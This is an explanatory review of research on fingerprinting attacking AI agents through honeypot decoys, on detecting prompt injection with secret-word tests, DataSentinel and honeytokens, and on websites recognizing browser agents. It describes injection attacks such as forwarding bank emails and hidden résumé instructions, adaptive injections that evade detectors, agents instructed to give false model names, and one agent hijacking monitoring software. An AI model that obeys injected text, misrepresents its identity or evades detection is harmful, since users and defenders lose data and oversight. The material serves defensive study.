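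Accepting the first name an agent gave would have identified the right model in 76% of runs. The rule identified the right model in 89%, missing only one of the runs in which the agent ever gave its real name. Taking the most common name would not work as well for an agent like Grok-4.6, which in one run made 123 connection attempts under 41 different names (not counting variant spellings) and gave its real name only once.

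If there is no valid name, Shibboleth compares the agent's writing with that of known models. It breaks each text into n-grams, here runs of two to five characters within a word, so "rollback" contributes "ro", "rol", "roll" and so on. It gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in other texts, and turns each text $x_i$ into a list of weights $\phi(x_i)$. The fingerprint of an attack with $n$ texts is the average

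$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i).$$

Each known model $m$ has a template $T_m$, the average fingerprint of its earlier attacks on the same decoy. The attack gets the name of the model with the highest cosine similarity,

$$\hat m = \arg\max_m \cos(f-\mu,\; T_m-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the stored fingerprints. Every agent that attacks this decoy writes about substations and keys. Subtracting the average removes much of this shared vocabulary, so the comparison depends more on how the models differ. Adding a new model requires only a few recorded attacks and no retraining. Sentence embeddings and other more complex methods did no better on known models, and worse on new ones.

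Shibboleth always gives the declared name priority over the agent's writing. In the Kimi-K3 run in OpenClaw, the declared name was enough for an identification, so Shibboleth did not use the writing. When Kimi-K3 attacked from OpenCode, another harness, it gave its name as "google/gemini-1.5-pro-002". That name is on the list of borrowed names, so Shibboleth had to rely on the agent's writing.

### How often the identification was right

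The evaluation covered 15 models, most of them in three harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code. Each agent received one of seven tasks, such as collecting passwords, keeping access after a password change, or getting in unnoticed. Pasquini and colleagues ran six attacks for each pairing of model and harness.

The templates were tested in three ways. In the easiest test, the stored attacks covered the same tasks and harnesses as the new ones. The second test used a task that was left out when the templates were built, and the third used a harness that was left out. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

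| Evidence | MCP decoy | A2A decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only, familiar tasks and harnesses | 45% | 54% |
| Writing only, unfamiliar task | 36% | 54% |
| Writing only, unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% |
| Name first, then writing | 90–91% | 92% |

The SSH decoy, which has only declared names to go on, was right 84% of the time.

Most of the combined accuracy comes from agents giving their real names. Analyzing the writing corrected only about a fifth to a quarter of the cases that the declared name had missed. Used alone, it performs well above chance, and the right model was among its top three candidates in 54% to 78% of runs, but its first choice would be wrong about half the time. Its accuracy also varies a lot between models. Averaged over the decoys, it identified Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

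The decoys may also be tuned to these particular models. Claude Opus 5 designed them and revised them over repeated rounds. In each round, agents attacked the current version, another agent used their logs to try to tell them apart, and the attackers answered questions about whether they had suspected a trap. These attackers ran on the five models that were hardest to identify, all of which were among the 15 in the final evaluation. Accuracy could be lower on models released later.

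A small deployment on the internet has recorded a few real attacks. In one, the decoy identified DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which the laboratory tests had included. A decoy can identify a new model or harness from a declared name without a template, but with a real attacker there is usually no way to check whether the name is true.

### Identifying the harness

Agents also name their harness when a decoy requires it, and did so correctly in 85% of runs on the A2A decoy and 81% on the SSH decoy. An agent's writing is less useful for identifying the harness, since the model chooses the words. But the harness controls how commands run and what the model sees of their output, and a decoy can measure both indirectly.

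Pasquini and colleagues built a fourth decoy for this purpose, a controller that appears to update a fleet of computers. Its log contains three fake credentials. Some harnesses automatically shorten anything that looks like a password or key before the model reads it, so the model may try to log in with the shortened version. The harnesses follow different rules:

| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
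|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part access token | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part access token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

Every harness passes on at least one credential intact, so the agent can always continue. If the agent is using one of these four harnesses and logs in with the whole three-part token, the harness must be OpenCode or Claude Code. A shortened token can identify the exact harness, because Hermes Agent replaces the missing part with three periods and OpenClaw replaces it with the single "…" character.

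The second measurement tests how the harness handles time limits. When the agent asks the controller to retry a failed update, the decoy holds the request for 150 seconds without replying. The agent has no reason to expect a delay, so it usually leaves the harness's default limit in place. Some harnesses end the command at that limit, while others let the model carry on with the command still running, in which case the decoy receives new requests while the old one is still open.

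The third measurement is whether commands run in parallel. The controller instructs the agent to check each failed computer before retrying, and the decoy takes a second or two to answer each check. If a model generates four check commands at once, some harnesses send them together and others wait for each answer before sending the next.

Each measurement rules out the harnesses that could not have produced it, and the answer is whichever harnesses fit every measurement. The rules for matching measurements to harnesses come from the source code of about twenty harnesses, so they can identify a harness that has never attacked the decoy before. They will need updating when developers change the harnesses' defaults.

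A model can interfere with some of these measurements, for example by setting its own time limit or requesting its checks one at a time. The method therefore treats a measurement as conclusive only when the model couldn't have produced the same result itself. Conclusive measurements identified the harness in 44% of runs and were never wrong. Weaker evidence identified it in another 47%, for a total of 92% after rounding, compared with 25% for guessing. Of the six errors, three came from misleading weak evidence and three from sessions of four to six requests, which were too short to measure anything.

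The test used only six models. Claude Opus 5 was the only one that ran in Claude Code, and it ran in no other harness, so some of the behavior attributed to Claude Code could come from the model. This matters most for the weaker evidence, which supplied more than half of the correct answers for Claude Code.

### Agents told to lie

An attacker can defeat the name requirement with one instruction. Pasquini and colleagues added a paragraph to each agent's system prompt telling it never to reveal its model and, whenever asked, to give the name of a particular real model outside the 15 instead. Six models then attacked the A2A decoy, five in Hermes Agent and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

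The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their real one in the other 8%. Identification from declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method also fell to 8%, because it accepts any valid name without analyzing the writing. Identification from writing alone fell only from 81% to 77%.

Those last two figures are much higher than the 51% to 54% in the main evaluation on the same decoy, and they probably overstate how well the method would work against a real attacker. The test covered six models and one task, gaining initial access. The templates came from attacks that included the same models, harnesses and task, and only the instruction to lie was new. The agents also weren't told to change how they write.

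Pasquini and colleagues propose accepting a declared name only if it belongs to a model with a stored template, and otherwise relying on the writing. In their test this raised combined accuracy from 8% to 79%, which is what one would expect from the other figures:

$$0.92 \times 0.77 + 0.08 \approx 0.79.$$

The fix works here because none of the three false names had a template. An attacker who picked a popular model such as Kimi-K3 would probably be using a name that has one, and the method would again accept the false name. The fix would also have rejected the declaration from DeepSeek-V4.1, which loses the main advantage of declared names. A defender could compare the name with the writing and treat a mismatch as suspicious, but the writing points to the wrong model about half the time, so many honest names would look suspicious too.

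### When the investigator sets the task

Methods that give the agent its instructions can get much better evidence. A customer can use them to check which model a coding service runs, as in an API audit. The defender of a server doesn't give the attacking agent its instructions, and so misses much of this evidence.

LIDAR, the method in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gives a coding agent three small programming jobs, each in two versions. In the first job, the agent fixes a bug, and only one version includes an instruction to run the tests afterward. In one version of the second job, the first test run fails with a temporary error. One version of the third includes an outdated test that contradicts the instructions. The agents can all end up with the same correct code, so LIDAR examines the steps they took. On the first job, for instance, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied.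 Kimi-K2.7 read the file again after editing it, and MiniMax-M3 also ran the tests.

LIDAR converts the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent checked its work after the last edit. It then compares the list of measurements $x$ with a reference $m$ from a known model, using the squared distance

$$d^2 = (x-m)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-m),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how much the measurements vary, separately and together, when the same model repeats the jobs. A difference in something that a model does inconsistently therefore counts for less.

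LIDAR identified the correct model out of 24 recent ones 91.4% of the time in OpenCode, 96.3% in mini-swe-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands, compared with 4.2% for guessing. LLMmap was correct 45% to 57% of the time in the same harnesses. When some of the tested models were missing from the reference set, LIDAR correctly identified 71% to 76% of the known models and mistook 12% to 15% of the unknown ones for known models.

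The verifier in these tests ran the harness on their own machine, recorded everything the agent did and had separate references for each harness. A defender under attack has none of this and does not know which harness the attacker is using. LIDAR's developers did not test it on unknown harnesses. A defender could set up a decoy with a step that fails once to see how the agent responds, but would see only the agent's next request, not whether the agent had first inspected a log or changed its plan.

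In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) also set the task, but they look for copying errors. They tell the agent to copy an awkward string, such as an ID number with an invisible character in the middle, exactly into a tool call. Models split text into tokens differently, and some splits make such a string hard to reproduce. GPT-4o usually copied that ID number correctly, while two Llama-3 models often added a line break that made the tool reject the call.

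The two Llama-3 models divide text identically, so their first error can't tell them apart. Their attempts to fix it can. The smaller model tended to cut the string short and fail again, and the larger one tended to rewrite the line break in a form that the tool accepts. Zhao and colleagues calculate the probability of a sequence of repairs $r_1, r_2, \dots$ after a first error $E$ under each candidate model $M$ as

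$$P(r_1 \mid E, M)\,\prod_{t \ge 2} P(r_t \mid r_{t-1}, E, M),$$

so each repair depends on the one before it. The first error alone identified the right model 66.8% of the time among six candidates and did no better than guessing between the two Llama-3 models. Adding the repairs raised overall accuracy to 96.0%, even though every substitute had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o.

That figure required 50 strings, while one string gave 65.2% and ten gave 92.8%. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may copy such strings more reliably. Every agent also used the same harness. Zhao and colleagues note that software that cleans up tool calls before sending them could hide some of the errors.

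Closely related models are hard to tell apart, even with full records of an agent's work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared how ten agents work and found that similar models, and models distilled from one another, behave more alike. A defender may therefore confuse a model with one trained on its output.

### What the model says about the attacker

In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who used DeepSeek in Hermes Agent to find and attack vulnerable servers. Unit 42 learned this from the attacker's exposed files rather than from the attacks. The agent had started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the attacker's configuration files, keys and session logs. "We were able to read through their configuration files," Unit 42's Andy Piazza told IT Brew.

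A successful fingerprint would have revealed only a small part of what those files contained. The attacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models and had tried Claude Code, so attacks with different fingerprints could have come from the same person. The AI-run attacks in the recovered session all failed. The confirmed damage, including data stolen from three organizations, came from attacks the person carried out by hand, so there was no agent to identify.

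Unit 42 concluded from the attacker's GitHub activity that they were a Chinese-speaking security researcher based in Zhuhai. It did not use the choice of a Chinese model as evidence. Anyone can use DeepSeek or Hermes Agent, and attackers use the same commercial products as everyone else. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyzes prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers, which were running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

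How strongly a shared fingerprint links two attacks depends on how common it is. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that two attacks came from the same person, who would use the same setup both times. Both turn out to involve DeepSeek in Hermes Agent. If 20% of all AI-run attacks use that combination, the probability rises to only

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 4.8\%.$$

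If only one attack in a thousand had the fingerprint, the probability would be 91%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that both identifications are correct.) A heavily modified harness could have a fingerprint that rare, but a popular model in a popular harness does not.

Proxies are another source of error. The attacker in Unit 42's case reached Claude Code and Codex through a third-party service, and audits of resellers have found endpoints that seemed to run a different model from the one advertised. An attacker may therefore not know which model they are using, and their agent could give the wrong model name even if nobody instructed it to.

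Security analysts traditionally link attacks to known groups by the techniques they use, and AI agents could make this less reliable too. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 public profiles of five hacking groups linked to the Russian, Chinese and North Korean governments and had it imitate them in attacks on a simulated company. In each attack, between 55% and 80% of the techniques it used were in the imitated group's profile. This doesn't show that the imitation would have fooled an experienced analyst, since many groups share common techniques. In 8 of the 10 attacks, the agent also took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to control the compromised machines, a technique that none of the profiles mentioned. An analyst who saw this in several real attacks might suspect that a single group was behind them, even if they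 had only the model in common.

Identifying the model can still tell investigators which company to ask for help. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) argue this about scam chatbots in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*. They also try to detect when two chatbots run the same hidden system prompt. This would be a much stronger link than a shared model, because unrelated scammers are less likely to have the same prompt by chance. However, they assume the investigator can talk to the chatbot.

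A provider can connect a session to an account, which the defender of a server can't do. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explores planting markers that the provider can later look for to find the right session, and tests this on hacking agents. In the July case, OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign, before Unit 42 shared its findings. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, there is no provider account to trace.

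## Can decoys reveal that one's own agent has been hijacked?

The agents in the honeypot experiments attacked servers because their operators told them to. A company's own agent can also do harm if it follows an outsider's instructions in an email, web page or file. The company knows far more about its agent than a server's defender knows about an attacking one, because it controls the agent's tools and can record everything the agent does. It can test each text before the agent reads it, or plant decoys that the agent has no reason to touch. Testing the text catches most ordinary injected instructions but can fail badly against attackers who prepare for the test. Decoys miss any harm the agent does with its normal tools.

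### How a text takes over an agent

An application usually joins the user's instruction and the material to be processed into a single prompt. The model has to infer from wording and context which parts are instructions. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarize six months of emails about bank statements. One email in the inbox contains a sentence instructing the assistant to forward those emails to an outside address. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction and the assistant can send email, the attacker gets the bank statements.

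The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully fix this weakness, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). The agency compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models don't inherently distinguish between the two.

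The owner of a hijacked agent may see nothing unusual. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, describe a job applicant who adds a line to a résumé in white letters on a white background. The line tells the model to answer "yes" when the hiring software asks whether the applicant has enough experience. The hiring manager sees a normal résumé and a normal answer. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) points out that students could use the same trick on homework that a model grades. An agent can also hide what it has done. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, an attack usually counted only if the agent did this.

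### Repeating a secret word

Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness to injections as a test for them. Before the agent reads an untrusted text, the defender gives the text to a detecting model along with a decoy instruction, which is to repeat a secret word and ignore everything that follows. If the word is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text. In symbols, the defender flags a text $x$ if

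$$k \notin g(k, x),$$

where $k$ is the secret word, usually a random string, and $g(k,x)$ is the detecting model's reply.

In one demonstration, a model was told to repeat the string "DGDSGNH" and was also given a sentence from a film review. With only the review sentence added, the model repeated the string. When the added text also contained a request to judge whether another review was positive or negative, the model answered "negative" instead of repeating the string, which revealed the injection.

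Yohei Nakajima proposed the idea on Twitter in 2022, and Liu and colleagues tested it in their benchmark. They used seven language tasks, such as correcting grammar and detecting spam, and tested every pairing of a user's task with an attacker's task. The table shows the range of results across the user's seven tasks, for an attack that combined several known tricks. All the detectors ran on GPT-4 except the last, which used a Llama 2 model.

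| Detection method | Injections missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 0–12% | 0–7% |
| Asking the model whether the text is safe | 0% | 15–93% |
| Checking whether the answer suits the user's task | 15–100% | 0–13% |
| Looking for improbable wording | 77–100% | 0–3% |

Known-answer detection was the best of these, but it did much worse against some simpler attacks. When the user's task was grammar correction and the attacker's was sentiment analysis, it missed 53% to 86% of injections for three of the four simpler attacks. Most of the missed injections succeeded. The test checks whether a text can override an instruction to repeat a word, but a text that fails to do that may still override an instruction to correct grammar.

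### Making the detector easier to hijack

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, tried to fix this by training the detecting model to be more vulnerable. A model that follows almost any injected instruction should almost always forget the secret word when a text contains one. They also trained it against simulated attackers who try to get past the test and still control the main model. Without the averages over many examples, the training objective is

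$$\min_g \Big[\max_{x'}\big(-\ell(k,\,g(k,x')) - \alpha\,\ell(y,\,f(x'))\big) + \beta\,\ell(k,\,g(k,x))\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a clean text, $x'$ is a text with an injection, $f(x')$ is the main model's output and $y$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ is small when a model's output is close to the target, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the goals. The simulated attacker looks for a text that makes the detecting model $g$ repeat the word and the main model produce $y$. The trainer then adjusts $g$ so that it fails to repeat the word on that text but still repeats it on clean ones. Three rounds of these two steps were enough.

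Training took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost $0.90 to rent. Each check took 1.6 seconds, about a tenth of the time the main model needed for its task.

DataSentinel missed at most 7% of injections from nine existing attacks. Against three attacks designed to evade it, it missed at most 6% for six of the user's seven tasks. On the seventh, sentiment analysis, it missed 87% of the injections from one of these attacks. The attacker's task was also sentiment analysis, so the attacker didn't need to inject an instruction, only oddly worded text that changes the model's answer from "negative" to "positive". Such text gives the detecting model no instruction to follow.

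Only one of 700 clean texts caused a false alarm, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% would do at least that well about 14% of the time. The test texts were also mostly short items such as film-review sentences and text messages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag harmless instructions, such as those in material a user pastes into a chatbot. An ordinary email asking someone to reply by Friday could presumably trigger a false alarm too.

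The DataSentinel study used injection-resistant models for both the test and the real work, and the test missed 99% of injections with one model and 95% with the other. About one in twenty of the missed injections still took control of the main task, which shows that a text that fails to override the test's instruction can still override another. Scores on the user's task also fell, from 0.65 to 0.45 and from 0.70 to 0.50, so an injection can do damage even when the model doesn't obey it.

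### The objection to secret words

Known-answer detection treats a correct reply as evidence that no injection has influenced the model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because the secret word sits in the same prompt as the untrusted text. Even without knowing the word, an attacker who knows how the test works can write an injection that passes it. The test also relies on the detecting model following injected instructions, which lets the attacker influence its reply.

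They express the problem with two probabilities. When a text contains an injection, the detecting model follows the defender's instruction anyway with probability $\varepsilon_1$ and follows the injection with probability $\varepsilon_2$. The detector misses an ordinary injection only when the model follows the defender, so its miss rate is $\varepsilon_1$. If the attacker has written the injection to pass the test, the detector misses it either way:

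$$\text{miss rate} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

DataSentinel's training reduces $\varepsilon_1$ but tends to increase $\varepsilon_2$. If $\varepsilon_1$ is 2% and $\varepsilon_2$ is 95%, the detector misses 2% of ordinary injections and 97% of prepared ones.

The experiments fit this account. DataSentinel detected between 1% and 13% of the prepared injections for six of the attacker's seven tasks. It detected 53.5% for the seventh, summarization, probably because its training had used that task. The injections then succeeded against main models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet up to 88% of the time. The attack didn't need access to any model's weights. DataSentinel was only about 1% better on older attacks, and up to 88% worse on the new one, than the same detection model before its special training.

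DataSentinel's developers had also tried two attacks written by hand with the test in mind, and their detector caught all of those injections. Catching a few such attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch the next one. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports another successful attack, optimized using the detector's weights. It succeeded every time, including on tasks not used to develop it.

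The developers do not appear to have answered the objection directly, but some of their other work bears on it. Two months before the critique, all five contributed to *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that researchers test defenses too narrowly and that existing ones work less well than reported. Three of them later contributed to *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a different kind of detector that looks for signs of an injection in a model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on a reply that the attacker can influence. The defender needs access to that activity, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide.

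### Decoys that no task needs

A honeytoken tests what the agent does after reading a text. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), Spitzner distinguished between honeytokens that are fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. The online service Canarytokens later made it easy to create decoy web addresses and documents. To monitor an agent, its owner might put a fake password in a folder that the agent can read but doesn't need. If the agent tries to log in with the password, it has gone beyond its task.

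Unlike a secret-word test, a decoy made from an ordinary fake asset doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to a special prompt. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of attacking agents, used such decoys for this reason.

The owner can also add decoy tools to the agent's harness. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes open-source software that watches for calls to tools with names such as "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". These tools do nothing and no legitimate task requires them, so the paper treats any call as a confirmed injection, "with one hundred percent precision". The paper infers this precision from the design, and it could be lower in practice. A model trying to find out why a task failed might call the decoy "internal_debug_console" with no attacker involved. The five default names are also public, so an attacker can avoid them unless the operator chooses others.

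A third kind of decoy is a random string in the system prompt. If the string appears in the agent's output, the agent has revealed at least part of that prompt. The Rebuff project popularized this technique in 2023.

There is little public evidence on how often hijacked agents touch decoys. Even for attacking agents, *Optional Traps* found few studies that compared a system with decoys to an equally secure one without them. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) studies how to calibrate decoys for agents that hold real credentials. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) reports that honeytokens can help detect and stop agents that exceed their assigned scope.

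### How often an alarm is right

Most documents an agent reads are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If a share $p$ of documents hijack the agent, and a decoy catches a share $t$ of hijackings and gives false alarms on a share $f$ of other documents, the probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent reads 100,000 documents, and one in 1,000 would hijack it. The owner is choosing between a detector that catches 95% of hijackings with a 1% false alarm rate and a honeytoken that catches 30% with a 0.01% false alarm rate.

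| | Detector | Honeytoken |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings caught | 95 | 30 |
| Hijackings missed | 5 | 70 |
| False alarms | 999 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 75% |

The detector's alarms are too unreliable to justify shutting down the agent each time, but the owner could withhold the flagged documents or have someone check them. This would block about 1% of harmless documents. Even when the alarm is right, blocking a document prevents the agent from doing what the user asked with it. Liu and colleagues point out in their benchmark paper that an attacker could exploit this to stop an application from working.

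The honeytoken's alarms justify a stronger response, such as stopping the agent and revoking its passwords. But they come after the hijacking, when the agent may already have done damage. A detector can raise the alarm before the agent reads the document.

These percentages depend on how common hijackings are. If one document in 100,000 hijacked the agent, even the honeytoken's alarms would be right only about 3% of the time. The honeytoken's advantage also depends on its very low false-alarm rate, which is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, an owner would need to run the agent on about 30,000 harmless documents without a false alarm. If the true rate were 0.1%, only 23% of the honeytoken's alarms in the example would be right.

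Using both decoys helps most against attackers who have prepared for the detector. If the two decoys catch hijackings independently, adding the honeytoken to the detector raises the number caught out of 100 from 95 to between 96 and 97. If attackers learned to pass the detector's test, so that it caught only 5, the honeytoken would raise the total to between 33 and 34, provided they had not also learned to avoid the honeytoken.

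### Harm that touches no decoy

A honeytoken would miss the hijackings described at the start of this section, because neither requires a password or an administrator's tool. The email assistant forwards the bank statements with the same tool it uses for ordinary messages, and the hiring software only has to answer "yes". Known-answer detection could catch both, unless the attacker had prepared for the test.

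| Decoy | What it detects | What it misses | Innocent cause of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word to repeat | A text that changes which instruction the detecting model follows | Text that sways an answer without giving an instruction, or that can pass the test | A harmless instruction in a document |
| Decoy tool | A forbidden action | Misuse of the agent's real tools | A model trying out its tools |
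| Fake password | An attempt to log in with it | Theft or damage that requires no new password | A task such as checking which passwords still work |
| Secret string in the system prompt | A leak of the text around it | Leaks of other information, or of the prompt in different words | A user who asks how the assistant works |

An agent can also leak a secret gradually. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* cites research in which a series of harmless-looking exchanges together revealed a company's secrets. An alarm that triggers only on one complete string could miss such a leak.

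Putting decoys closer to valuable data may catch more thefts but also cause more false alarms. The email assistant's owner could add a fake bank statement to the inbox, with a link that raises an alarm when opened. A thief who received the forwarded emails might click the link. But an honest assistant would also find the statement when the owner asked for a summary, and might open the link to read the details. The owner would then get a false alarm and a summary containing invented transactions.

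An alarm doesn't show why the agent touched the decoy. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that a malicious add-on or a tampered model can also make an agent use resources "it was never explicitly directed to use". Or the model may have gone beyond its task without outside influence. To find the cause, the owner has to check what the agent read and did before the alarm, so the decoy is much more useful if the harness keeps a complete log.

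## What can websites and network observers learn from an agent's activity?

A company can log everything its own agent does, but a website the agent visits can observe only the connection and what happens on its pages. The networks in between can observe even less. In controlled tests, researchers have used this evidence to identify the agent product almost perfectly and the underlying model less reliably. Knowing the product or model doesn't identify the person the agent works for, but websites usually have other data to combine with it.

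### What a visit leaves behind

Each stage of a web connection reveals something about the visitor. The table follows *Fingerprinting* (Darous, 2026), an article from the research lab of France's data-protection regulator, and adds behavior.

| Evidence | Examples | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Internet address, size and timing of packets | The website and the networks in between |
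| Start of encryption (TLS) | Encryption methods the software supports, name of the website | The website and the networks in between |
| Request headers | Browser name and version, preferred languages | The website |
| Browser properties | Screen size, time zone, fonts | The website, using a script in the page |
| Behavior | Clicks, scrolling, typing, pauses | The website, using a script in the page |

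The list of encryption methods a program offers when it connects can help identify the program, because the list depends on the software library that makes the connection. A scraping program written in Python usually offers a different list from Chrome's. Companies that handle traffic for a website, such as Cloudflare, may also be able to decrypt the requests and read the headers.

What websites and network observers can learn depends heavily on where the agent runs. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on a user's own computer connect from the user's internet address, often through the user's ordinary browser. Cloud agents run on the provider's machines. ChatGPT Agent always connected from Cloudflare's network, while Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use mostly connected through household addresses in the United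 States.

### Recognizing the model from clicks and pauses

*Known By Their Actions* tests whether a website can identify the model behind an agent from behavior alone. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions using Wikipedia and chose products on Amazon. They all ran in the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and carries out its clicks.

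A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes to the millisecond. The researchers turned each session into 41 measurements, such as the average time between clicks and how widely the clicks were spread across the screen. They trained an XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on half of the 1,050 tasks and tested it on a quarter.

The macro F1 score, averaged over the 14 models, ranged from 73% to 79% across the four sets of tasks. Random guessing would score about 7%. The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. At the low end, GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 45% on one set of shopping tasks.

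Timing was the most useful evidence, especially how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied. Adding random delays between actions sharply lowered the original classifier's score. A classifier retrained on delayed sessions reversed most of that drop by relying more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed.

Pauses could also reflect the server that runs the model. To check this, the researchers ran three open models with two different serving programs. A classifier trained on data from one program and tested on data from the other still scored 83% to 84%. They did not vary the hardware or the server's location, which could matter more.

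The fingerprint depends heavily on what the agent is doing and where:

| Training data | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The same set of tasks | 73–79% |
| A different set of tasks on the same website | 41–56% |
| Both sets of tasks on that website | 71–81% |
| Tasks on the other website | 26–30% |

Changing the harness lowered scores even more. In a test with six models and a second harness, Browser Use, classifiers scored 80% to 83% when trained and tested on the same harness, but 10% to 21%, about the same as guessing, when tested on the other. Training on both harnesses brought scores back up to 74% to 81%. A website therefore needs training examples collected on its own pages with each harness it expects to see.

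Those examples are fairly cheap to collect. The full experiment took about three days and $2,890 in API charges, and retraining the classifier on all 14 models takes about three seconds.

Short visits reveal much less than long ones. The average macro F1 was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. It was also difficult to recognize that a model was missing from the training data. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify on some tasks when it was in the training data. When it was left out, the classifier usually labeled it as a known model more readily than it did the models it had been trained on.

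### Recognizing the product

*Known By Their Actions* assumes that the website already knows its visitor is an agent. Three other studies from 2026 try to detect whether a visitor is an agent, and also to identify the product or harness.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared how seven agent products and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. The agents' typing was especially distinctive. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern filled in most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters. All seven agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked, while the students' pointers moved continuously.

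*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduced MARK, which combines request timing, TLS, headers and behavior on the page to identify agents. The study recorded 30 runs from each of six agent systems and 30 sessions by people. Browser Use was easy to recognize because 89% of its requests contained header combinations that a real browser would not send. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical connections and headers, so MARK could reliably separate them only by what they did on the page.

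Fayolle and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish six agents, three older browser-automation tools and people without using behavioral data. Its accuracy was 60% with IP addresses, 45% with TLS data, 93% with browser properties and 99% with all three.

| Study | What it identifies | Evidence | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Known By Their Actions* | The model, in a known harness | Behavior | 73–79% macro F1 |
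| Wang and colleagues | The product, or a person | Behavior and browser properties | F1 of 1.00 |
| Kang and colleagues | The product or harness, or a person | Timing, TLS, headers and behavior | 100% accuracy |
| Fayolle and colleagues | The product or automation tool, or a person | Address, TLS, headers and browser properties | 99% accuracy |

The last three rows do not show that a website can identify the model. Kang and colleagues ran three of their harnesses with the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences between them came from the harness. Each of the other agents ran its own company's model, so model and product varied together. Knowing the product can still narrow down the model. Claude for Chrome, for instance, runs Anthropic's models. A website could identify the product and then apply a model classifier trained for that harness, but none of the four studies tested this.

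The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well these methods would work on the open web. When Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a task it had not seen, its F1 score using behavior alone fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97, but many of those properties belonged to the test computers. Atlas, OpenAI's browser, was tested only on a Mac. The classifier using browser properties alone learned to label that Mac's fingerprint as Atlas even when Claude or Browser Use produced it, and other users' Macs would have different fingerprints.

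Fayolle and colleagues ran all their local agents on two Linux laptops. Kang and colleagues used the same instructions and the same seven pages in every run.

Some behavioral clues may not last either. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Kang and colleagues report that Claude and ChatGPT agents moved the mouse between clicks. The two studies tested different software, including a Chrome extension in one and Anthropic's computer-use tool in the other. A website that relied on a jumping pointer to detect agents could miss some of them.

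Existing defenses may also fail to stop an agent that a website recognizes. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, the controls fully blocked only Manus, a product that identifies itself. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every barrier when running Claude Sonnet 4.5, including CAPTCHA puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors.

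### Timing in encrypted traffic

An internet provider or Wi-Fi operator may be able to observe the connection between a user and a language model, though it can't see clicks on an encrypted page. Many services send a reply while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the words but not when the packets arrive.

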